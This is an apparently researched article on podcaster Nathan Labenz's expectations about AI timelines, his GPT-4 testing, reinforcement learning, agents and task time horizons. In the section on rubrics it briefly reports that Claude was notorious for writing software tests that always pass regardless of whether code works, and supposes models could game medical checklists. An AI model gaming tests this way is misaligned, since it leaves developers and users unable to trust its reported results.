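# Nathan Labenz's expectations on AI timelines and transformative AI

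## Who Nathan Labenz is and how he states his expectations

Nathan Labenz is an American technology entrepreneur who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution and calls himself an "AI scout", meaning someone who surveys the whole field of artificial intelligence and reports on what it can do. He is confident that AI will transform the economy and daily life within years, but much less sure of the exact dates and the form the technology will take. He also doesn't claim to know whether it will go well, and usually puts his p(doom), the probability that AI leads to catastrophe for humanity, at 10 to 90%.

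### From Waymark to scouting

Labenz came to AI while trying to improve the product at Waymark, a company he founded and used to run that makes video advertisements for small businesses. Its customers originally built their own ads from templates, and many got stuck because they couldn't think of anything to say. Around 2020 and 2021, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became good enough to write a first draft for them, and Labenz refocused the whole company on using AI this way. He said in a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Zooming Out on AI, from the Nick Halaris Show*, that an ad had often taken the customer an hour, plus $100 and a wait of about two days for a human voice-over, while AI could produce a complete 30-second commercial in 30 seconds. The business roughly doubled in 2023.

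His outlook changed as a side effect of that work. Waymark needed software that could write scripts, choose photographs and speak, and he watched all three abilities improve at once because of the same neural network design, the transformer. He reasoned that if a single approach could do all that, it would soon do much more. He handed the chief executive's job to a colleague, kept a research role at Waymark, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, and in 2023 started the podcast with Erik Torenberg as co-host. By the end of that year, a survey of AI developers had ranked the show third among the podcasts they listened to, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with its own podcast.

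Labenz was already using the scout label in May 2023, when he explained what such work involves in an episode of The Cognitive Revolution, *Scouting the AI Revolution* (2023). The AI Scouting Report, a three-part video course, followed that July. He wanted it to give listeners the equivalent of an advanced high-school course in 90 minutes, and he left economic impact and predictions to the last part, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report Part 3*. He has kept giving new editions, including The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Scouting Report* for a law school's certificate programme in San Francisco.

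### What he means by powerful AI

In February 2026 two Yale students, Owen Zhang and Will Sanok Dufallo, asked Labenz on their podcast whether the world was on the cusp of artificial general intelligence (AGI). His answer, which he rebroadcast in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*, is the clearest statement of what he expects. He first set the term aside, saying that it has no privileged definition and leaves people talking past each other. He then said that "powerful AI that is better than the vast majority of people" at nearly all cognitive work was "pretty clearly" on the horizon, though it might not be better than the very few top experts in each domain.

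He prefers this lower bar because he thinks an AI that outdoes most accountants will change accounting, even if the best accountant can still beat it. His own example was the sommelier. He does not know whether AI will ever match the best human palates, or whether anyone will bother to train one to do so, and he considers the search for such niches a distraction from the large question. He does expect niches to remain, because AI ability is what the field calls "jagged". Models do some things amazingly well but fail at others that look easier, and they are still easier to trick than people are.

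Dufallo then asked whether Labenz was predicting that human experts would keep an edge. Labenz said no, he was just unsure whether they would. He would not be shocked by further discoveries that let AI surpass people outright, but he did not think it clear that this would happen in the next few years.

Besides finding the term AGI vague, Labenz objected later in the same conversation to defining it as something that does everything better than humans, because he thinks that definition carries a good deal of ideology. He has also started opening some of his interviews by asking guests how "AGI-pilled" they are. Otherwise, he and a guest can spend an hour discussing AI's effects while imagining quite different systems.

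"Powerful AI" also causes confusion, because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the same term differently. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 recommendations to the US government, in which the company said it expected systems in late 2026 or early 2027 that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Labenz's threshold is far lower and has no date, so reading Anthropic's meaning into his words makes him sound much bolder than he is.

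His definition of powerful AI is also loose. He gives no test for "vast majority" or "pretty much all", and he has stretched related terms before. The contents list in The Cognitive Revolution's *Empathy for AIs* includes a chapter of the 2023 course titled "We now have human-level AI (That does not mean human)", yet in 2026 he still described powerful AI as on the horizon. The difference is probably the one he drew in a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, where he said that models were very good at bite-sized tasks but that whole jobs remained a little beyond them. On that reading, powerful AI arrives roughly when models can handle whole jobs too.

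### The technical terms he relies on

A language model gets its broad knowledge from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. In reinforcement learning, or RL, which comes afterwards, the model tries a task and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. Labenz explained one common version, group relative policy optimization, in the February 2026 interview. The model makes a batch of attempts at the same question. The training program scores them, compares each score with the rest of the batch, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the better attempts more likely. It scores only the result and doesn't specify which word should have come next, so RL is easiest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

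A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, largely by RL, to work through a problem at length before answering. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in January 2024, Labenz described how agents are usually built. The core is a language model with a long set of instructions on which databases it can search, which tools it can call and exactly how to call them. The model acts, reads the result or the error message, and tries again.

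To compare agents over time, researchers often use the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. So a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes. By mid-2026, models were completing software tasks that would take a professional a full day, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

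### The present before the future

Labenz does surprisingly little forecasting for someone people consult about the future. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours pressed him on this in the January 2024 interview. Wiblin could see a case for forecasting, since people who look only at today's models may dismiss them and miss where they are heading. He could also see a case for focusing on the present, since people can check claims about current models, while a claim about 2027 is a guess.

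Labenz replied that he was all for forecasting and found much of it compelling, but that his own motive was different. He said "the future is now", meaning that people know so little about existing systems that much of what they imagine as the future has already arrived. He thought that learning more about these systems would give people a healthier respect for what might come next, "and even a little fear".

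Labenz cited researchers at Carnegie Mellon who had connected GPT-4 to a chemical database and to the controls of a physical laboratory, creating a system that could produce a sample of aspirin on request. He also cited the start-up MultiOn, which had just shown its browser agent passing California's online driving test. People on Twitter had described the chemistry work as AI doing science. Labenz called that a bit of an overstatement, because the system could carry out procedures that it could look up but could not come up with a good hypothesis for a new cancer drug.

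Labenz watches for thresholds rather than dates. He told Wiblin that he wanted to know at once if an AI began to deceive its user, or if a general-purpose model had what he calls a eureka moment, an insight beyond what human experts already knew. He also tracks how large a goal an agent can break into parts and achieve by itself. The founder of the AI company Inflection proposed testing whether an AI could make a million dollars online, but Labenz thought that bar was probably too high.

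This method is limited because even exact knowledge of what models can do now doesn't show how fast they are improving. Labenz can say which thresholds matter and whether models have crossed them, but he has to extrapolate like everyone else to predict when they will cross the next one.

Labenz admits that he can no longer keep up even with current developments in AI. He told 80,000 Hours in November 2023 that he had aimed to have no major blind spots, and had managed it through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023. By then the number of new research papers each month had probably almost doubled within a year. In 2024, on Consistently Candid, a podcast about AI safety, he called scouting inspired but also "fundamentally flawed", because a complete account of AI was turning into a complete account of society. He still put describing "what is" ahead of saying what anyone ought to do about it, because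 he thought there was enough confusion about the first.

### Few dates and fewer odds

Labenz usually speaks of "the next few years" when he discusses timing. In February 2026 he told Zhang and Dufallo that if economy-transforming AI didn't arrive in the next few years, the most likely cause would be a major blow to the factories that make advanced chips, such as a Chinese move on Taiwan. He called that a tail risk, so he evidently expects such AI within a few years. He mentioned 2028 in the same conversation, but only to say that the current argument about training methods will probably seem irrelevant by then.

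Labenz came closest to giving a general probability in 2024, when he told Nick Halaris that there was always a chance progress would stall and that he could not put it below about 10%. He thought progress would more likely than not continue, in which case the big change would probably come "over the next few cycles", a cycle being a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In five years, he said, the world "could be extremely different". Because 10% was his minimum for a stall and he said only that the world *could* be different, these remarks don't imply a 90% chance of transformation within five years.

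Labenz does not give a median year for powerful AI in his interviews, or a probability that it will arrive by a given date. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts how fifteen forecasters, most of them individual researchers, have moved their median dates since about 2023, and Labenz is not among them. The lack of specific dates makes his predictions hard to score, since "the next few years", which he said in 2024 and again in 2026, covers different years each time.

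He would probably answer that he does not need a date. When he first read Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, in 2006 or 2007, he thought of the danger as he did of asteroid strikes, as very unlikely but serious enough that somebody should be watching for it. He now thinks powerful AI is coming, but his case for taking it seriously still does not depend on certainty. In the February 2026 interview, he said that his claims did not have to be "guaranteed proven right" for the possibility to motivate people. He was contrasting himself with those who expect every advance in AI to run into another bottleneck. He allowed that they may be right, and said he might even welcome it if AI stopped improving once it could do projects that take a person about three months. But nobody had explained to him what the permanent barrier would be, and he thought the worst mistake would be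 to assume there was one and do nothing.

Labenz's argument for taking the possibility seriously is hard to fault as a case for preparing, but it isn't evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. The argument holds equally well whether the chance is 20% or 90%, and whether the date is 2028 or 2040.

### A spoken record

Nearly everything above was spoken, much of it unscripted, and survives mainly in software-generated transcripts. The Cognitive Revolution warns readers that its transcript of the February 2026 conversation may have errors in wording and speaker names. One remark appears twice in that transcript, because the episode opens with a clip of it, and the two versions differ. The clip's version counts a person who does not expect to see "AI" until 2035 as a bear, or sceptic, while the version in the full conversation has "AGI" instead of "AI".

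Titles and introductions also tend to make stronger claims than Labenz does in conversation. The introduction to the rebroadcast states that "the singularity is near", but in the recording Labenz would not commit to predicting that AI will surpass the best humans within a few years. The students' own posting, The Intelligence Horizon's *Nathan Labenz*, describes him as arguing that AI will "completely transform" the economy and geopolitics in the coming years. That is a fair summary of his general view, though the wording is the hosts'.

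Labenz is also a professional interviewer, and interviewers often take positions to see how a guest responds. In August 2026 he pressed two guests from Inherent Laboratories, whose small research model directs a much larger one, with the assumption that the larger model should be in charge. That assumption may not reflect his own beliefs. He also has money at stake in some of these interviews. He told those guests on air that he was a "very minimal angel investor" in their company, and the production notes add a stake through a venture fund, a16z Scout Fund IV.

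Another hazard in quoting Labenz is that some recordings use an AI clone of his voice. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Upside and Downside Case for AI*, the podcast's second episode, included a segment on being replaced by an AI host. In 2024 an "AI Nathan", built with ElevenLabs speech software, read the introduction to the Halaris interview while Labenz was in Brazil. In 2026 he and Prakash Narayanan began a live show, AI in the AM, which The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #4* (2026) describes as running most weekday mornings. The podcast feed carries highlights from the show, and in at least some of them a clone of Labenz's voice reads the narration between clips. The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026) calls that narration "strictly orienting" and says all verdicts come from a host or guest on tape. Even so, its list of quotable lines opens with narration about a small model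 running a big one, attributed to Labenz, though such narration is no guide to his opinions.

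## What testing models himself led him to expect, 2022 to January 2025

Until summer 2022, the dangers of AI seemed to Labenz "largely like a future concern". That changed at the end of August, when OpenAI gave Waymark, a customer known for useful feedback, early access to an unnamed model that later became GPT-4. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months. In spring 2023, he said in the Future of Life Institute's *Nathan Labenz on the Cognitive Revolution, Red Teaming GPT-4* that he had already been fairly convinced AI would be a big deal, but that the testing had shortened his timelines.

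### Two months with GPT-4

ChatGPT did not exist yet, and getting useful output from the best public models took a lot of work. Labenz began by testing the new model on tasks that earlier models had failed. Waymark had spent about a year collecting examples to get a usable video script out of GPT-3, and the new model wrote one from instructions alone. It could also count words, which matters when a commercial has to fit into 30 seconds. He asked for the opening sentences of several children's stories, each exactly seven words long, and got them. Within two weeks he was telling OpenAI to expect economic transformation.

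He based that conclusion mostly on role-play. In March 2023, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, he explained that he told the model it was a doctor, an immigration lawyer or a car mechanic, then played himself as the client. He used only real problems from his own life, because language models make things up and a layman can't easily tell. He could then check the model's answers against what the professional had said and how things had turned out.

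The example Labenz retells most often is about a dental treatment he had as a teenager. A dentist stuck a lump of white material to the back of a tooth, on the theory that his tongue would push against the lump and straighten the tooth. Labenz described this to the model in a couple of sentences. It replied that none of the possible explanations sounded like standard or evidence-based dentistry, and mentioned that dentists harden one such material with ultraviolet light. Until then, Labenz had forgotten that his dentist had used a light. The model recommended grinding the lump off, as a second dentist had done, though it also predicted a numbing injection that he never got.

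He ran about 20 of these simulations. In one, he played his grandmother, who was nearly 90 and had trouble with her iPhone, and the model talked him through the email app without being able to see the screen. In another, it named a specific energy-saving bulb for the 30-year-old light fixtures in his basement. The link it supplied was fake, but the bulb existed and he bought it.

Labenz soon began using the model instead of Google, because it answered directly and made up far less than its predecessors. For medical and legal questions, he also came to prefer it to finding a professional, booking an appointment, driving there and sitting in a waiting room for a short piece of advice. He remained sceptical of its answers and checked facts. A conversation of about 45 minutes, the most the model could hold in memory, would have cost roughly a dollar at the prices OpenAI later charged.

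Labenz told 80,000 Hours that GPT-4 beat the average person at most tasks and was closing in on experts. He said it came closest to experts on routine work with established good practice, but had "no eureka moments". He had looked hard for a subject in which it consistently beat human experts and found none. OpenAI had asked testers not to run automated benchmarks, so he tried individual exam questions by hand and put the model at about the level of a mid-to-late undergraduate in science and mathematics.

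This is good evidence about what GPT-4 could do. Choosing cases with known outcomes kept him from being impressed by fluent nonsense, and he says he did not cherry-pick the successes. At launch, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored at the 90th percentile on the bar exam but only about the 50th on an advanced high-school calculus exam, which also fits his account. But 20 conversations can't measure how often a model goes wrong, particularly when the same person is both patient and examiner. Labenz more or less conceded this when he told the Future of Life Institute that he prefers to ask what a model can do with some effort, rather than what it will do reliably, and that the list of things it never gets wrong was fairly short.

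Reliability also mattered a great deal in another of his experiments, an early agent built on GPT-4 that could hand parts of a job to fresh copies of itself. Queen Elizabeth had just died, so Labenz asked it whether she was still alive. The model made a sensible plan and found the right web pages. It then wrote code to check whether a headline contained the exact words "Queen Elizabeth dies", found no match, and concluded that she was alive. Another copy, assigned to check the result, approved it. Labenz tried warning the model about its overconfidence, but he never solved the problem in his own tests.

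In a consultation, the human reads every reply and can catch a mistake before it does damage. Nobody did that for the agent, and one silly check three levels down ruined the answer. Much of the economic value Labenz foresaw depends on this kind of unsupervised work. He argued in 2023 that even a model that matched experts 1% of the time could compete with them, since it cost about a hundredth as much, provided there was some way to tell the good answers from the bad. GPT-4 could not yet do this itself.

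### What he forecast in 2023

Labenz compared AI's coming effects to the industrial revolution but expected them to arrive faster. He told the Future of Life Institute that about three generations had passed between the first crude pumps at coal mines and a good steam engine, whereas AI was already general when released and could spread worldwide at once. He thought society would need an updated social contract, perhaps with some form of universal basic income, but said he didn't have the answers. He and Torenberg discussed the subject for an hour in The Cognitive Revolution's *Will GPT-4 Cause Economic Transformation?* (2023), including a "shrinking category of work" for people and a coming shift in white-collar morale.

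Labenz made his most specific forecasts in Part 3 of the AI Scouting Report, in July 2023. He told The Cognitive Revolution's audience to expect a lot of economic impact in software "over the next couple years". He expected programming to be among the first industries to change because a computer can test whether code works. He showed results in which GPT-4, given five attempts per problem, solved about twice as many hard coding problems as human users did. He said people still had to design whole systems, but he could see AI writing most lines of code in the not too distant future.

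He was much more careful about employment, and said he had no "timeline to job loss by any means". Torenberg raised the usual example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more people. Labenz agreed that the example might apply to AI. If programmers became ten times as efficient, many software projects that had been too expensive would become worth doing, and the number of programmers might rise for a while. He doubted this would last, since branch staff now sell mortgages and AI might learn to do that too.

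Labenz also discussed a study by OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania that split jobs into tasks and assessed which ones a language model could greatly speed up. By his reading, a model could speed up at least half of the tasks in about half of jobs, but four fifths of the tasks in only 5 to 10% of jobs. The most exposed jobs required a lot of education, and manual work was the safest for now. He thought this matched his own finding that GPT-4 was strong on routine expertise. The study did not estimate when employers would start using the models.

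He was less cautious about how quickly companies would adopt AI that already worked. When Wendy's announced an AI order-taker for its drive-throughs, he asked what stood in the way of a large-scale rollout and answered, "Probably not much at this point."

He reasoned in a similar way about self-driving cars. He had borrowed a neighbour's Tesla and let it do most of the driving on an eight-hour trip from Detroit to Ohio and back. Afterwards he believed the system was probably safer than a human driver, and he thought the general view that such cars were a decade off was denial. But the trip covered perhaps 500 miles. In the insurance study of Waymo's driverless cars that Labenz read out a few months later, in a recording replayed by 80,000 Hours, human drivers caused 1.11 injury claims per million miles, or one in about 900,000. Nearly any driver, good or bad, would get to Ohio and back without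 hurting anyone. His trip could show that the car handled junctions and dark country roads, but whether it is safe enough for mass use depends on failures too rare for a single passenger to see.

He expected the next models to get past the barrier at expert level. GPT-4 would gain vision, longer memory, better tools and training in particular fields, and he thought each would help. He was unsure whether AI would then go on to match the insights of a human genius. A model might level off because it had only human writing to learn from, or it might connect fields in ways that people can't. He considered both outcomes "very live" and expected the answer within "2 to 3 years tops", or by the summer of 2026. That was about right, since AI was proving well-known open problems in mathematics by the second half of 2026. He guessed that AGI, in OpenAI's sense of an AI that outperforms humans at nearly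 all economically valuable work, needed one or two more conceptual breakthroughs, or possibly none.

By November 2023 he was speaking of an "apparent rapid takeoff of capabilities". In the AI field, "takeoff" means a period when AI improves so fast that people struggle to respond. He had seen a real jump between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but one jump isn't enough to show how fast capabilities are improving. In 2022 he had told OpenAI's staff that they released a new generation about every 18 months. GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, nearly two and a half years after GPT-4, although OpenAI released its first reasoning models in between.

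### From "no" eureka moments to "precious few"

Labenz revised one part of his verdict within about a year, changing "no eureka moments" to "precious few" in the half of the 80,000 Hours conversation that came out in January 2024. He did so because of *Eureka*, an October 2023 paper by Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues at NVIDIA and several universities.

The paper concerns reward functions, the code that scores a robot's attempts during reinforcement learning. They are hard to write. If the score for spinning a pen depends only on completed spins, a robot hand that starts out by dropping the pen never learns which of its movements were slightly better. Experts therefore add partial credit by trial and error.

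Ma and colleagues gave this job to GPT-4. Their program showed it the code of a simulated environment and a plain-English description of the task, and GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate reward functions. The program trained a simulated robot with each one, then told GPT-4 how the best had performed and asked for improvements, for five rounds. Across 29 tasks and ten types of robot, GPT-4's reward functions beat human experts' on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on the paper's normalised scale. When the training was further divided into stages, a simulated hand learned to spin a pen.

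A general-purpose model had beaten specialists at specialist work, which Labenz had looked for in his own tests and not found. It's unclear how much of this success came from insight. GPT-4 got 80 tries per run and an automatic score for each, and a person with that much patience might also have improved on the experts' code. But its reward functions often bore little resemblance to the human ones, and a few worked better even though they pulled in nearly the opposite direction, which suggests it was doing more than refining a known answer. "Precious few" seems a reasonable update after one success, in simulation, on a problem where a computer could score every attempt.

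He had another example by January 2025. Researchers had reported that a model trained on proteins seemed to have learned a recurring structure before any human knew of it. But the model was specialised, so the result didn't show that a general-purpose model could do the same.

### "A little slower than I had expected"

On the podcast AI Summer that month, Labenz said that the previous 18 months had gone "a little slower than I had expected". He added that this was "probably more so on the adoption side than the fundamental technology" (*Nathan Labenz on the future of AI scaling*, 2025). In July 2023, at the start of that period, he had seen little to stop AI from taking orders at every Wendy's. Models had since gained longer memories, better tool use and the ability to handle images and sound, but few people had made them part of everyday life.

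In 2023, Labenz had blamed public denial for the delay in adopting self-driving cars, and a chip shortage for OpenAI's failure to release GPT-4's vision feature widely. Neither reason explains very well why an office worker wouldn't use a capable model that is available.

Labenz had seen evidence for a better explanation during the GPT-4 tests. He told 80,000 Hours that many of his fellow testers showed little understanding of how to use language models, and that one had reported no improvement over GPT-3. Labenz was sure they were using the model wrong and posted better prompts. He was probably right, but OpenAI had invited these people to examine its best model. If they could miss the difference, an ordinary company was likely to take years to put it to use. An OpenAI employee had also warned him that the company had been excited about earlier models, only for the public to miss their potential.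 Labenz took this as a sign that OpenAI underrated its own creation, but the employee's caution turned out to be the better forecast of adoption.

His own experience was a poor guide to what others would get from a model because he was an unusual user. He had two free months, knew how to write prompts, enjoyed checking the answers and needed nobody's permission. Others would get at most about as much from a model in the first year as he could on the first night.

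At the end of 2024 the programmer Simon Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, described a new dominant view that making models bigger had stopped working. On this view, no lab had produced a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. Labenz replied on AI Summer that nearly all the leaders of the field were saying progress was still on the steep part of the curve. They had information that outsiders lacked, but they were also using that claim to raise money.

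His latest tests had mixed results. In The Cognitive Revolution's *AI AMA*, recorded around the end of 2024, he described giving reasoning models a game of tic-tac-toe with an X in one corner, an O in the corner below it and X to move. X can force a win by taking a third corner, which makes O block, and then the last corner, which threatens two lines at once. Nearly every answer was wrong. Several models only repeated that perfect play always ends in a draw, and one misread the board. But when he asked two of the same models for new neural network designs inspired by biology, their ideas impressed him, though he expected many to fail.

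Labenz still expected rapid progress over the next few years. He told listeners considering learning to code to do what they wanted, but not to spend years betting that AIs wouldn't come to dominate programming, because it was "plausible enough that they might".

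## Why he expects reasoning models and agents to keep improving

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and it disappointed many people. In the New Yorker, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport argued that "progress on large language models has stalled". Labenz answered him that October in *Is AI Stalling Out?*, a conversation with Torenberg on The Cognitive Revolution.

### The dispute over GPT-5

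In Torenberg's summary, Newport argued that training on far more data greatly improved models from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and then to GPT-4, but that the next step brought much smaller gains. He therefore saw little reason to worry about what future models will do and was more concerned about the present. He had watched students work with AI and concluded that it spared them mental effort but didn't necessarily help them finish faster.

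Labenz agreed about the students, and admitted that he often tells the AI to try again because he doesn't want to read its code. But he thought it was strange to conclude from this that AI was levelling off. He considered the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about as big as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. He thought people had missed it because OpenAI had released so many models in between that they were comparing GPT-5 with o3, a reasoning model only a few months older. The launch also went badly. GPT-5 used software called a router to send hard questions to a reasoning model and easy ones to a faster, weaker model, but at first the router was broken and sent everything to the weaker model.

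He then listed advances since GPT-4. GPT-4 could originally take in about 15 pages of text, while the best models of 2025 could reason over dozens of research papers. GPT-4 had struggled with high-school mathematics, but in summer 2025 models from several companies reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, the top score had risen from about 2% to 25% in roughly a year. Google's AI co-scientist, which splits the scientific method into steps and runs a model on each, had also proposed the right answer to a virology problem. Scientists had just confirmed that answer in the laboratory but not yet published it.

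All this is hard to reconcile with a general stall, but Newport's point about scaling was narrower, and Labenz conceded part of it. He agreed that GPT-5's gains came from the training after pre-training, and that it was probably no bigger than the models before it. His evidence was SimpleQA, which tests whether a model knows obscure facts. Models of o3's generation scored about 50%, and GPT-5 did no better. GPT-4.5, a much larger model, scored about 65%, but it cost more than ten times as much to use as GPT-5, and OpenAI withdrew it. Labenz concluded that bigger models still learned more, but that developers were getting a better return from RL and had moved their effort there.

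Labenz said developers could see at least two more years of similar progress ahead. He also pointed to the previous five years, in which scaling and fairly small changes had fixed weaknesses that people expected to last. That record is better evidence than the developers' own confidence, though he acknowledged that scaling has held so far but is not a law of nature.

### Whether his own dates moved

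Several forecasters whom Labenz respects pushed back their dates that summer, which confused him. He asked the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz about it in September, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, since GPT-5 was slightly above the trend on METR's time horizons. Mowshowitz explained that very early dates depend on a big surprise, so they become less likely whenever a major release is merely on trend. He had sharply cut his estimate of the chance of AGI in 2025 and 2026 but had barely changed his view of 2030.

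One of those forecasters, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen reasonably good arguments for expecting a time horizon of about eight hours by then. GPT-5 reached two hours and 17 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but without the jump that the earliest dates required.

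Labenz's timeline hardly changed after GPT-5. He told Torenberg that he simply takes his range from the heads of two leading labs, 2027 from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 2030 from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. He still thought 2027 was possible and 2030 as likely as before. A moment later he spoke of "28, 29, 30", so he may have come to see the early end as slightly less likely. Anthropic also sets a higher bar for powerful AI than he does, so if Amodei is right, AI should meet Labenz's bar sooner.

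That December, in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI 2025 → 2026 Live Show*, he was still confident that AI would reach "something that will qualify" as AGI. He added that capabilities might progress "not quite as fast as I predicted", but not too differently.

### The case for reinforcement learning

In the February 2026 interview that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Zhang asked whether developers could reach transformative AI just by scaling up RL. Labenz thought they probably could, if that meant systems that do "most of the cognitive work in the economy", and he thought models were already fairly close. Developers had scaled pre-training so far that the next step was very expensive, but they had barely begun to scale RL, so at first the same money brought more improvement when spent on RL. Labenz said he had no inside information, but he guessed that by the time of the interview the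 returns from the two were roughly equal, so companies would invest in both.

If RL isn't enough, Labenz expects researchers to find another method, because the number of researchers and experiments and the supply of computing power are all growing exponentially. A few years earlier, people had asked whether pre-training could reach AGI before the text ran out, but they stopped asking once reasoning models arrived. He guessed that by 2028 a couple of new methods would make the question about RL seem just as dated.

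Dufallo objected that this precedent was misleading. Developers had combined a new method, pre-training on text, with RL, which is one of the oldest ideas in machine learning, and there might not be another existing tool like it. Labenz thought this scenario unlikely, and said that even if it happened, the timeline would probably shift only a little, because developers would keep scaling RL. This is the weakest part of his argument, since one successful switch from pre-training to RL isn't much of a basis for expecting another on time. However, he only needs a new method if RL stops producing gains first.

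How far RL can go depends on how well its lessons carry over to new subjects. Labenz doubts that a model can succeed in a field it has never trained on, but he thinks general habits of reasoning do transfer. His main example comes from the paper on R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in January 2025. During RL, the model began to stop partway through a problem, write that it was having an "aha moment", and start again with a different approach, a habit that is useful in almost any subject.

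Labenz also pointed out that the model was already quite capable before RL, and that its pre-training text included people describing such moments. So RL may have made a rare behavior common rather than creating a new one. That would still make the model much better at hard problems, but it would be weaker evidence that RL can take models beyond what people already know.

### Work without a right answer

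RL needs a score, and Zhang asked where the score would come from in writing or therapy, where no computer can check the answer. Labenz said developers could use rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer should contain. He cited HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, which by his count has 49,000 criteria. A model might earn 5, 10 or 15 points out of a possible 25 instead of a pass or fail. If every attempt fails, the model has nothing to learn from, but if one earns 5 points and another earns 10, training can push the model towards the better attempt.

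Writing and applying rubrics takes much expert labour at first. Labenz said OpenAI had worked with more than 250 doctors, but that its latest models now graded medical answers better than the doctors did. Once a model can do the grading, developers can score far more answers at much lower cost. Labenz had also used the latest models intensively during his son's cancer treatment and judged them to be on the level of the hospital's senior physicians.

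HealthBench shows that doctors can turn much of their judgement into a checklist, but because it is a test, it doesn't show that training on such checklists produces good judgement. Medicine is also a field where professionals agree about a lot, and Labenz expected rubrics to work best in such fields. He thought fiction would be different, and imagined fans of romance or hard science fiction scoring stories and shaping models to their own tastes.

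Models also learn whatever earns points, even when it isn't what the developer wanted. Labenz had told Torenberg that Claude was notorious for writing software tests that always pass, whether or not the software works. If a model can cheat on something as concrete as a software test, it can presumably learn to satisfy a medical checklist without giving good advice.

### Long projects and poor memory

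Dufallo raised the harder case of managing a rocket project. Everyone can agree on whether the rocket flies, but the manager has to make many small decisions about people, money and engineering before anyone finds out, and one launch is little evidence of which decisions were good. Labenz accepted that such feedback is sparse and expensive, since nobody can launch a million rockets to train an AI.

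Labenz called doubts that AI could pursue one goal for decades, as Elon Musk has with settling other planets, "pretty valid skepticism". But he replied that most human work isn't like that. Most people come in each morning, work out where they left off, and do the next thing.

He then imagined losing his memory every night. Each evening he would write down what he had done, what had gone well, what had failed, what feedback he had received and what to do next. In the morning he would read the notes and carry on. He thought he could become pretty effective this way on projects lasting a week, a month or maybe a quarter. An agent is in a similar position because it can hold only a limited amount of text at once and starts each new session with no memory of the last one. When Labenz's coding agent crashed, he would open a new session and tell it to resume, and it could. He said agents weren't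 great at managing their own memory yet, but were far better than they had been three months earlier.

This is a good argument that a month-long project doesn't require an unbroken month of thought. But in the example Labenz forgets only the day's work, and keeps all his skills and his knowledge of how people behave. A new employee spends weeks picking up things about a workplace that nobody writes down. Labenz acknowledged that models don't learn on the job like this. He thought this explained why many people get so little from them, since the user has to supply all the background and often doesn't know how. He guessed that the next big advance would make models easier to use more than smarter, and that an AI colleague would join the office chat and work out over a week or so how to be useful.

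Labenz half hopes progress will stop once an agent can do a quarter's worth of work in a day for a couple of hundred dollars. People would then get much of the abundance they hope for, with less risk of losing control to an AI that plans decades ahead.

### Yann LeCun and world models

The AI researcher Yann LeCun makes the more basic objection that predicting the next word is the wrong foundation, and that powerful AI will need a different kind of system that models how the world works. Labenz partly agrees. He dislikes that the whole industry is scaling a single design and would prefer that researchers explore several, since the human brain has many different parts and is probably more robust as a result.

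Labenz thinks language models have some understanding of the world, because developers no longer train them only to predict the next word and because researchers have found concepts inside them. In an experiment known as Golden Gate Claude, researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the activity inside Claude into millions of distinct patterns. One pattern corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude kept talking about the bridge.

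Changing the pattern changed what Claude wrote, which is strong evidence that the model uses the concept. The experiment resolves only part of the question, though Labenz called it "pretty well resolved". A model can have a concept of a bridge without understanding the physical world well enough to plan in it, which is closer to LeCun's concern. Labenz answers that a world model need not be perfect, since people got by without relativity until the twentieth century.

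In October 2025 he also predicted that developers would combine language models with specialised models for biology, materials and robotics, much as they had already combined text and images. At the December live show he guessed that robots were about four years behind chatbots, and that he might want a robot at home by 2030.

### From two hours to a working week

Labenz made his most checkable forecast about agents in October 2025, when the best time horizon was about two hours. He assumed that horizons would double every four months rather than follow the slower seven-month trend, "just to be a little aggressive". At that rate the horizon would grow eightfold in a year, to 16 hours, or two working days. After another year he expected agents to handle about two weeks of work. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who appeared on the December live show, also thought agents might do a day or two of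 human work by the end of 2026.

The length of task that AI models can finish has grown faster than either a seven-month doubling time or Labenz's four-month one would predict. METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, and that length is doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from GPT-5's score, a seven-month doubling time would have given about 10 hours by 20 November, and Labenz's four-month one would have given a little over 30.

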